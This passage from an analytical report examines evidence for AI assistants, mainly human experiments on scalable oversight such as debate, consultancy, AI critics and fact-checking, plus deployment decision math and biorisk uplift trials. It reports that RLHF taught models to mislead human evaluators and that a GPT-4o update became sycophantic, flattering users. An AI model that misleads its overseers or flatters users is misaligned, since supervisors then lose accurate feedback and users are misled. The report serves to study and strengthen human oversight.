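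Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research, and Kelly and colleagues admit that small teams may struggle to find the resources to follow them all. A team that wants to find out why people misunderstand its chatbot shouldn't have to follow every guideline.

### What carries over to AI assistants

A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, and patients mostly don't need to learn how to take it, whereas an AI assistant may change every month and its benefit depends on how people use it. Usability research handles changing products and differences between users much better than drug trials do, but it is much worse at measuring benefits.

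| Practice | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **From human-computer interaction** | | |
| Watching a few users, then fixing the design | Finds common faults cheaply before a trial | Gives no usable estimate of the benefit, and misses rare failures |
| Interviews and recordings | Help explain why people gained or lost | Don't establish how often it happens |
| Customary sample sizes | Show what other teams could afford | Don't show what a claim of benefit needs |
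| **From clinical trials** | | |
| Testing in stages | Settles the model, instructions and tasks before the main trial | A timetable of many years, by which time the model may be gone |
| Registration and one primary outcome | Work as well for an assistant as for a drug | Some outcomes worth studying emerge only after people use the assistant |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | Estimates the effect of offering people the assistant | Doesn't give the effect on those who use it |
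| Blinding | Graders can work without knowing who had the assistant | Participants nearly always know |
| Two trials, or one plus confirmatory evidence | A second trial with a different design guards against luck and hidden flaws | Assistants have no equivalent of a well-understood biological mechanism |
| Non-inferiority trials | Suit assistants whose main benefit is saving labor | Need an existing procedure that is known to work |
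| Monitoring for harm | Has to continue after release | Past safety data may not apply to the next version |

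## Testing whether assistants help people supervise AI

Some assistants are meant to help people check the work of other AI systems. AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people also review the code and plans that AI agents produce. Both tasks get harder as the work becomes longer and more specialized. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. They hope people will judge an answer more accurately with an assistant that criticizes it, argues against it or explains it than they would alone.

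Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether such an assistant works. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Supervisor with an assistant | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Approving everything unread | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The assistant raises accuracy from 86% to 90%, but the supervisor now catches a third as many errors and is no more accurate than someone who doesn't read the answers.

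### Supervisors who know less than the experimenters

Researchers have to know the right answers to score supervisors. But if the supervisors know them too, researchers learn little about supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors do. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than the supervisors but worse than experts. The supervisors work without the experts, who only check the results at the end. In practice, an answer key usually replaces the experts.

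In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried this with the simplest possible assistant, a chatbot that people could question freely. One group of five people answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another group of five had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it properly. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 different ones without it.

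| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, simple prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the chatbot beat both people alone and the chatbot alone, but these figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who, without help, scored far higher than the others (84% and 89%). The design needs supervisors who know less than the AI, so leaving them out made sense, but it removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors don't.

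People may not need any skill at supervising to get this exam result. If they know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they will score 57%. If they instead accept the chatbot's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. That matches the observed score, even though nobody has caught a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer.

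Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably talk longer about harder questions. But a strategy of "answer if you know, otherwise defer" will add less as models learn more of what people know.

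### Debate and criticism before 2025

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, a supervisor could recognize the truth even if they couldn't find it alone.

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer about a story. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All the workers could scan the story. Some also saw quotations from it, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy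 further.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counterarguments to the team's earlier test, because a real debate includes replies. It also used only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. With only a mild incentive to skip uncertain questions, judges who read both rounds of argument were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not significant.

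Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result when they hid the story from the judges, who saw only the arguments and any short quotations the debaters revealed. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

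Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable benefit. The result for human debaters is fragile because the test treated all the sessions as independent, though the same few people produced them. If this overlap inflated the variance by a factor of 1.5, a modest design effect, the p-value would rise to about 0.09. The consultancies also began months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of people, and the researchers could only partly adjust for these differences.

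Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid the stories from judges, but used AI debaters and had software check every quotation. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations. Across 953 judgments, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

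Criticism is a simpler form of help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compares code critiques from a model trained at OpenAI to write them with critiques from contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The assistant therefore clearly improved on people working alone, but the people contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

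### Why the debate results differ

Part of the difference comes from whether the judges could consult the story. In both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments they could, so an argument had less to add. When Michael and Khan hid the story, the judges learned about it only through the debaters. Quotations may explain much of the benefit in these later experiments, since they helped even in the first one. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence of this kind, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

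The length of the exchange also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because adding a second round didn't help Parrish's judges. Judges in Michael's experiment could keep asking for more rounds, and took 2.7 on average. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements.

The judges and debaters also differed in skill. Parrish's first judges were online workers in a hurry, while Khan's had weeks of practice. In Michael's experiment, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. The debaters' skill may explain why AI debate failed for Michael but worked for Khan. Michael's GPT-4 debaters often repeated quotations, while Khan's debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one.

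The choice of comparison may matter most. Parrish compared debate with reading the evidence yourself, while Michael and Khan compared it with listening to a consultant who is wrong half the time. Real models are usually right much more often than that. Dishonest human consultants fooled Michael's judges 40% of the time, which means judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants were honest in nine cases out of ten, judges would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), about the same as with debate.

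This calculation assumes that judges would treat a more honest consultant the same way, though they would probably trust it more. It still shows that "debate beats consultancy" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A developer would also want to know whether debate beats showing people the model's preferred answer and its reasons. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which any method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern leading model.

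### Newer experiments with people

Recchia's team tested that comparison in two preregistered studies. They chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the team told participants that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the chatbot, which was below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers. Showing people arguments for both sides didn't help overall. It seemed to help when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

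The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check it. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI scored 73%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because they took any true detail as confirmation of the conclusion.

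*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a more realistic task, in which paid raters checked whether sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people scored 71% and the AI 61%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

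The team then tried nine kinds of assistance on these harder sentences, with about 72 people per condition. Search results with selected evidence raised individual accuracy from 69% to 73%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's overall verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong (64% compared with 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

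The advice to "show evidence, not verdicts" is sensible, but the support for it is weaker than it looks. The p-value for evidence was 0.023, which would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. In a larger follow-up, evidence raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but the people without help had done their ratings earlier, when they had less practice. In a later round, the system reached 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters. Evidence had no detectable benefit in that round, and the full set of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people's ratings worse.

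In a newer test of debate, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known scientific developments, with no hidden text. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51% to 49% with a single consultant.

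This supports debate less than the paper's title suggests. If everyone in the debate group had just guessed again between the two statements, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people, which gives the final 58% a confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Improvement in only one group also doesn't establish that the groups differ. The final scores with debate and with consultancy differ by 9 points, but the interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24.

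*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. One assistant showed three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Another split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The researchers compared the majority answers of three raters with those of an AI working alone.

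| Accuracy of three raters' joint answer | No assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Three possible answers** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions the AI got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 37% | 21% |
| **Task split into parts** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got right | 78% | 89% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36% | 22% |

With either assistant, overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with the first assistant and 85% with the second. Shi and colleagues warn that these are observational comparisons, so something other than the assistants may explain part of the drop. The AI answers used in the comparison also sometimes differed from the ones raters saw. But a drop this large in the cases that matter most is a good reason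 to test an assistant on those cases separately.

The lost corrections would have been valuable because people and the AI made different mistakes. A perfect referee choosing between their unassisted answers would have reached 78%, compared with 65% for the AI alone. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. None of the automatic referees that Shi's team tried achieved much of the possible gain on average.

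### Approval, confidence and agreement

An AI that learns from people's approval may learn to get approval it doesn't deserve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models to give answers people rate highly. People judged answers from before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each. The tasks were short computer programs and questions about stories.

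The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. A company that tracked only approval would have thought its model was improving. These numbers don't apply directly to current systems, because the models are now old and the evaluators were short of time, though people who rate a modern model's answers are often short of time too.

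Supervisors' confidence doesn't show that an assistant helps. In Bowman's experiment, people's average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% with the chatbot, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. In Michael's human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

Confidence can still help people decide which judgments to check again. When Khan's team kept only debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. This approach compares judgments made with the same assistant. If people's average confidence rises after they get an assistant, that may only mean that the assistant sounds confident.

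Agreement between supervisors has a similar problem. If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, though they often disagree. If all three instead copy an assistant that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. A manager who measures quality by agreement would prefer the supervisors who copy the assistant.

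### Explanations and interpretability tools

Researchers often say that explanations of an AI's decisions, and interpretability tools that show something about what happens inside the model, help people understand AI or know when to trust it, but they seldom test this with people. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers about explainable or interpretable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) included a study with people.

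The keyword search probably missed some studies. Many of the other papers may be about mathematics or debugging, and so not need human participants. But even if five times as many papers included a human test as the search found, more than 96% would still lack one.

Existing tests can measure the wrong thing. A common one is a proxy task, in which people see an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. Suppose the explanation shows that a bank's AI rejects every loan applicant under 25. People can then predict that it will reject a 23-year-old, but they still can't tell whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

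*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compared a proxy task with real decisions about the fat content of meals. Results on the proxy task did not predict how well people made the decisions with the AI's help, and neither did their trust in the system or their preferences between explanations.

Even people with technical expertise can misuse interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using popular tools and found that they often trusted the tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A tool can therefore be faithful to the model and still mislead the person reading it. To find out whether a tool helps with supervision, researchers have to give it to some supervisors and not others, then compare how many faults each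 group finds.

### How good the evidence is

The experiments on assisted judgment have become larger since 2022, but few of them resemble professional supervision.

| Study | People judging | Material | The AI's or debaters' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 contractors | Exams and stories | Natural |
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | 194 online workers | Stories | Deliberate |
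| Michael and colleagues | 19, mostly student debaters | Stories | Deliberate |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | Stories | Deliberate |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants, then 106 freelancers | Law, medicine and Lojban | Natural |
| Jain and colleagues | About 72 paid raters per condition | Sentences from real AI answers | Natural |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 online participants | Scientific claims | Deliberate |
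| Shi and colleagues | 416 paid raters | Eight sets of safety-related tasks | Natural, in the AI's own judgments |

Participants' lack of expertise is now a bigger weakness than sample size, although several of the larger studies divide their participants among many conditions, which leaves fewer people in each. Most participants knew little about the subject by design, because they stand in for future supervisors of AI that knows more than anyone. They are a reasonable substitute for supervisors who lack information, but a less convincing one for a senior engineer who understands the subject well and still can't follow 10,000 lines of code in an afternoon.

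Story questions are also a strange model of supervision, because each has one right answer that someone can prove with a few quotations. A supervisor may have to judge a research plan that no quotation can settle. Jain's fact-checking tasks and McAleese's code review tasks are much closer to work that AI companies pay people to do.

Deliberate errors let researchers make half of the answers wrong, which gives them plenty of chances to see whether people notice. Researchers can also use them to test whether a method works against an adversary. But a model may lie badly when told to. Michael's judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant was arguing for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Natural errors are more realistic and can be harder to spot, because the model presents them the same way as its correct answers. But they are rarer in good models, so a study needs many more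 answers to collect enough.

### A study that would justify relying on an assistant

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI critic when they decide whether to approve code written by AI agents. A convincing study would recruit engineers who do this job and randomly assign them to review code with the critic or with their usual tools. It would also measure how many faults the critic catches alone. If engineers with the critic catch no more faults than the critic alone, the company can't count their review as much of an extra safeguard.

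The main outcome should be the share of serious faults that engineers catch. The researchers should also set a limit in advance on how much good code the engineers may reject, because otherwise an engineer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. They should report separately on the faults that the critic missed, because a critic built on a similar model may overlook the same problems as the coding agent.

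A separate team could establish which code is faulty by spending days on each sample, running extensive tests and recording what went wrong later. Most of the faults should be natural, but some should be planted to cover dangerous kinds that rarely occur. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers a useful model for the practical arrangements, although it concerns court cases, not AI supervision. In that experiment, people reviewed case files for up to ten minutes each, and those with and without the assistant sat in separate rooms.

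If engineers catch 60% of faults now, a study needs 353 faults per group, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. With 20 faults per engineer and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, that increases to about 1,020 faults and 51 engineers per group. If one sample in 20 is faulty, each engineer has to review 400 samples. Making a quarter of the samples faulty would cut this to 80, but people who find faults that often may stay more alert than they would at work. The researchers could use the higher fault rate for the main comparison and check the result on a smaller group with the normal rate.

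The study should last long enough for the engineers to get used to the critic, since Jain's results changed as raters gained practice. It should also include a round in which the coding agent has been trained further to win the engineers' approval. If the engineers then approve more faulty code, as Wen's evaluators did, the critic isn't a safe source of training feedback, even if it works well for ordinary review.

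When the company replaces the critic or the coding agent, it should at least repeat a smaller version of the study with new faults. How large that version must be depends on how much harm a missed fault would cause.

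## How much evidence a decision should demand

Anyone relying on an AI assistant to find faults in a bank's payment software should want better evidence that it helps than someone using one to write emails, because missed faults can do far more damage than clumsy emails. A simple calculation can show how much better that evidence should be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an assistant either helps or doesn't, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it. Let B be the gain from deploying an assistant that helps, and H the loss from deploying one that doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it helps, deploying it is worth *p*B − (1 − *p*)H on average, and not deploying it is worth nothing. Deploying is therefore the better choice when:

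*p* > H / (H + B)

If the loss from deploying an assistant that doesn't help is the same size as the gain from deploying one that does, the assistant only has to be more likely than not to help. If the loss is nine times the gain, the probability that it helps has to be above 90%. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability only has to be above 10%, so it can make sense to deploy an assistant that probably doesn't help.

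As with new drugs, *p* depends on both the trial and how plausible the benefit was beforehand. Suppose the starting probability, or prior, that an assistant of a certain kind helps is 20%, and a useless one has the usual 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favor. The table covers 1,000 such assistants, of which 200 help.

| Evidence | Helpful assistants that pass (of 200) | Useless assistants that pass (of 800) | Chance that one that passes helps |
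|---|---|---|---|
| One significant trial, 80% power | 160 | 20 | 89% |
| One significant trial, 20% power | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Two significant independent trials, 80% power each | 128 | 0.5 | 99.6% |

If H is nine times B, a significant result from one good trial falls just short of the 90% bar. A significant result from the trial with 20% power is much weaker evidence, even at the same significance threshold, because few helpful assistants would pass it. Requiring significant results from two good trials easily meets the bar, but it also rejects 72 of the 200 helpful assistants.

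These figures assume that a trial can mislead only by chance. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that lets any assistant pass, such as a scoring method that rewards fluent writing. One significant trial with 80% power then gives only a 63% probability that the assistant helps. A second significant trial of the same design leaves the probability at 63%, because it would share any flaw in the first. If the second trial's design is different enough that its flaws are unrelated, the probability rises to 92%.

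The rule also leaves out that real assistants help some people and harm others, that a seller may not mention failed trials, and that the gains and losses may go to different people. A company that counts only its own losses will demand too little evidence if most of the harm would fall on its customers or on strangers.

### When another study is worth its price

A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a hospital group would gain $1 million over two years from an assistant that helps and lose $9 million from one that doesn't. After one good trial, the expected result of deploying it is a loss of about $110,000 (0.889 × $1 million − 0.111 × $9 million), so the group should hold off. If it runs a second trial with 80% power and deploys only after another significant result, the expected gain is:

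0.889 × 0.8 × $1 million − 0.111 × 0.025 × $9 million ≈ $690,000

The second trial is therefore worth up to $690,000, but waiting for its results usually reduces that value. If the trial takes six months of the two years for which the assistant will be useful, it is worth about $510,000. If it takes 18 months, it is worth only about $170,000, and the group might do better to skip it.

A decision needs less evidence when it can be reversed. Suppose an office of 50 people is considering a writing aid at $30 per person per month. If the aid works, it saves each person $80 worth of time a month, for a net gain of $90,000 over three years. If it doesn't work and the office has signed a three-year contract, the office wastes $54,000, so buying is worthwhile only if the chance that the aid works is above 37.5%. If the office can cancel after three months, it wastes only $4,500, and the required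 chance falls to about 5%.

If the office starts with a 20% probability that the assistant helps, it should refuse the contract but take the cancellable subscription. Even a perfect study could save it only $3,600 on average, because there is an 80% chance that the study would prevent the $4,500 loss. That would not pay for a trial with 393 people per group.

The option to cancel helps only if somebody finds out that the tool isn't working. An office that relies on staff impressions could keep paying for years, since people can believe a tool speeds them up when it slows them down. Cancelling can also get harder over time, as staff forget how to work without the tool or refuse to give it up.

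### A writing aid, a clinical tool and a supervisor's assistant

A careful test on a few staff is usually enough evidence for a writing aid. The main exception is when the user is a trainee who needs to learn to write, because relying on the aid could keep them from learning.

How much evidence a clinical tool needs depends on what it replaces. Clinicians who use AI Consult still make the decisions, so if it proved useless, the losses would mainly be some wasted attention and the occasional bad suggestion. The two randomized studies are reasonable grounds for keeping it.

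If the assistant replaced supervision by senior doctors, more mistakes could reach patients, and the loss might be nine times the gain. The decision would then require 90% confidence that the assistant helps, which the two studies can't justify because they didn't test that use.

Claims that an assistant helps people supervise other AI systems need the most evidence. An assistant with a blind spot will probably miss the same kind of fault in every review, for every supervisor who uses it. The failure may also stay hidden, since supervision is how people would normally discover it.

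Suppose the loss from relying on a bad supervision assistant is 99 times the gain from relying on a good one. Relying on an assistant is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is good exceeds 99%. Two good trials would raise that probability to 99.6%, but a 1% chance that both share a flaw that lets any assistant pass would lower it to 94%. Repeating the same design would not remove this risk. Most of the existing experiments used supervisors with little expertise, which is the kind of limitation that similar trials share.

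It may be easier to reduce the possible loss than to become 99% sure. A company can keep a second, independent check, or limit what an AI agent can do before a person reviews its work. If those measures cut the loss from 99 times the gain to 9 times, the required confidence falls to 90%, and the same two trials are enough.

### When help is the danger

Researchers who study misuse may be tempted to claim that a model does not help people do harmful things, such as make biological weapons. The same rule applies, but the decision here is whether to release the model without special safeguards. B is what everyone gains from avoiding unnecessary safeguards, and H is the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed.

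A null result is now the favorable one, so the worse mistake is missing a real effect. Suppose the loss is again 99 times the gain, and the prior probability that the model gives no dangerous help is 70%.

| Power to detect dangerous help | Chance of a null result if the danger is real | Chance that the model is safe after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 74% |
| 80% | 20% | 92% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% |
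| 99% | 1% | 99.6% |

A null result from the smallest trial raises the probability of safety only from 70% to 74%. Even the conventional 80% power is far too low, and raising it to 99% takes about 2.3 times as many participants.

Without recruiting more participants, researchers could swap the two error rates of an ordinary trial. They would accept a 20% chance of a false alarm to cut the chance of missing a real danger to 2.5%. A null result would then make the model 98.7% likely to be safe. The biology trial with 153 novices had far too little power for its null result to establish safety.

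Precautions can be reasonable before anybody has shown that a model is dangerous, because justifying a precaution takes weaker evidence than proving a danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models let amateurs develop biological weapons. It also concludes that Anthropic was still largely justified in turning on stricter safeguards, because the tests leave the danger plausible.

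### Small trials in system cards

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because OpenAI's 2024 trial tested an older model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without its model Claude. Those without Claude used the internet, which Anthropic says it chose as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative. That comparison is sensible, but a trial with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations or more.

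The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that a small trial can still be useful. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable.

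People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the internet group. Their best protocol had two, so none of the twelve people did as well as the *average* that Anthropic was watching for. This is fairly convincing evidence that the model did not reach that level with these biologists, who had 16 hours each, but it is much weaker evidence about a team with several months.

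The trial is too small for finer comparisons. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for people who used the even older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. Opus 4.6 may not have been worse, since the earlier group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and chance could also explain the gap.

By June, Anthropic found it much less clear than before whether its models crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

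The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also reworded this threshold, from AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model can now give the kind of help the old wording described and still fall below the threshold. The old wording may have been too vague to apply, but changing a threshold as models approach it raises the same suspicion as choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data.

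### Surveys of a few employees

Anthropic also wanted to know whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of progress into one. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. One person in 18 is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly 0% to 27%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It gave more weight to its staff's daily experience with the model, which suggested that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers.

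Anthropic's technical staff also estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that a gain of this size would not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic never published the question. "Four times as productive" could mean that people's current tasks would take four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as valuable as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings. The second claim is much stronger, because people use AI for many minor jobs they would otherwise skip.

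Redwood's rough model assumes that a fourfold speedup of all work would multiply research progress by 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.15. The model attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to growth in computing power, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take only a 5.3-fold speedup of work. The survey result was therefore about a tenth of the danger level by Anthropic's calculation and about three quarters of it by Redwood's.

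Redwood doesn't believe the fourfold figure under the stronger meaning and guesses, with low confidence, that it is 1.55 times. It wants outsiders to run such surveys and publish the exact questions. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 was a step toward this.

A single answer can change such averages a lot. In an earlier survey for Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, according to a reader quoting it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%. Anthropic can survey more than 16 people, since it has asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they use Claude.

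Bigger surveys can still measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) asked people how much more *valuable* AI made their work, because it thinks estimates of speed are biased upward. People answered about 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. METR used a convenience sample and acknowledges that it has little ability to test whether these perceptions are accurate.

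Usage records have similar limits. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the study of its own staff's transcripts, gave upper bounds on time savings that ranged from 1.5 to 13 times for seven employees. Surveys and usage records are good for noticing changes that need a proper study, but a major safety decision shouldn't rest on them alone.

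### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the evidence behind the release.

The automated tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else, and the users who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

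OpenAI measured the wrong outcome, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, but people often like being agreed with. If a helpful update and a flattering one would both pass such a test 80% of the time, passing it doesn't change the probability that the update is helpful. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so its test partly measured what it had trained the model to achieve.

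The testers' doubts should have made OpenAI less confident before it looked at the ratings. Another week of testing would have had little downside. The harm from a bad release grows with the time it takes to notice and reverse the mistake and with the number of users, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI began rolling out this update on a Thursday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day. But users could see this fault in almost any conversation. They would not have noticed a gradual loss of skill, or a small rise in bad medical decisions, over a weekend.

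OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good and the only warning is a tester's judgment. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Both changes are sensible, but volunteers may be keener than most users, and testing with them doesn't replace measuring the right outcome.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

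Becker's Hospital Review describes a more cautious release in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne medicine without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits how much harm a mistake can do.

Supervision loosens in stages. The table shows what reviewers could conclude if they found no serious errors.

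| Patients | Physician's review | If there have been no serious errors by the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | The true error rate is probably below 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The true error rate is probably below 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

("Probably" here means with 95% confidence.)

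Most of this order makes sense. In the first stage a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and in the second a physician can still correct it soon afterwards. But if the system makes a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will be affected. Weekly samples can also be slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and reviewers checked 20 a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week and about a 93% chance over three months.

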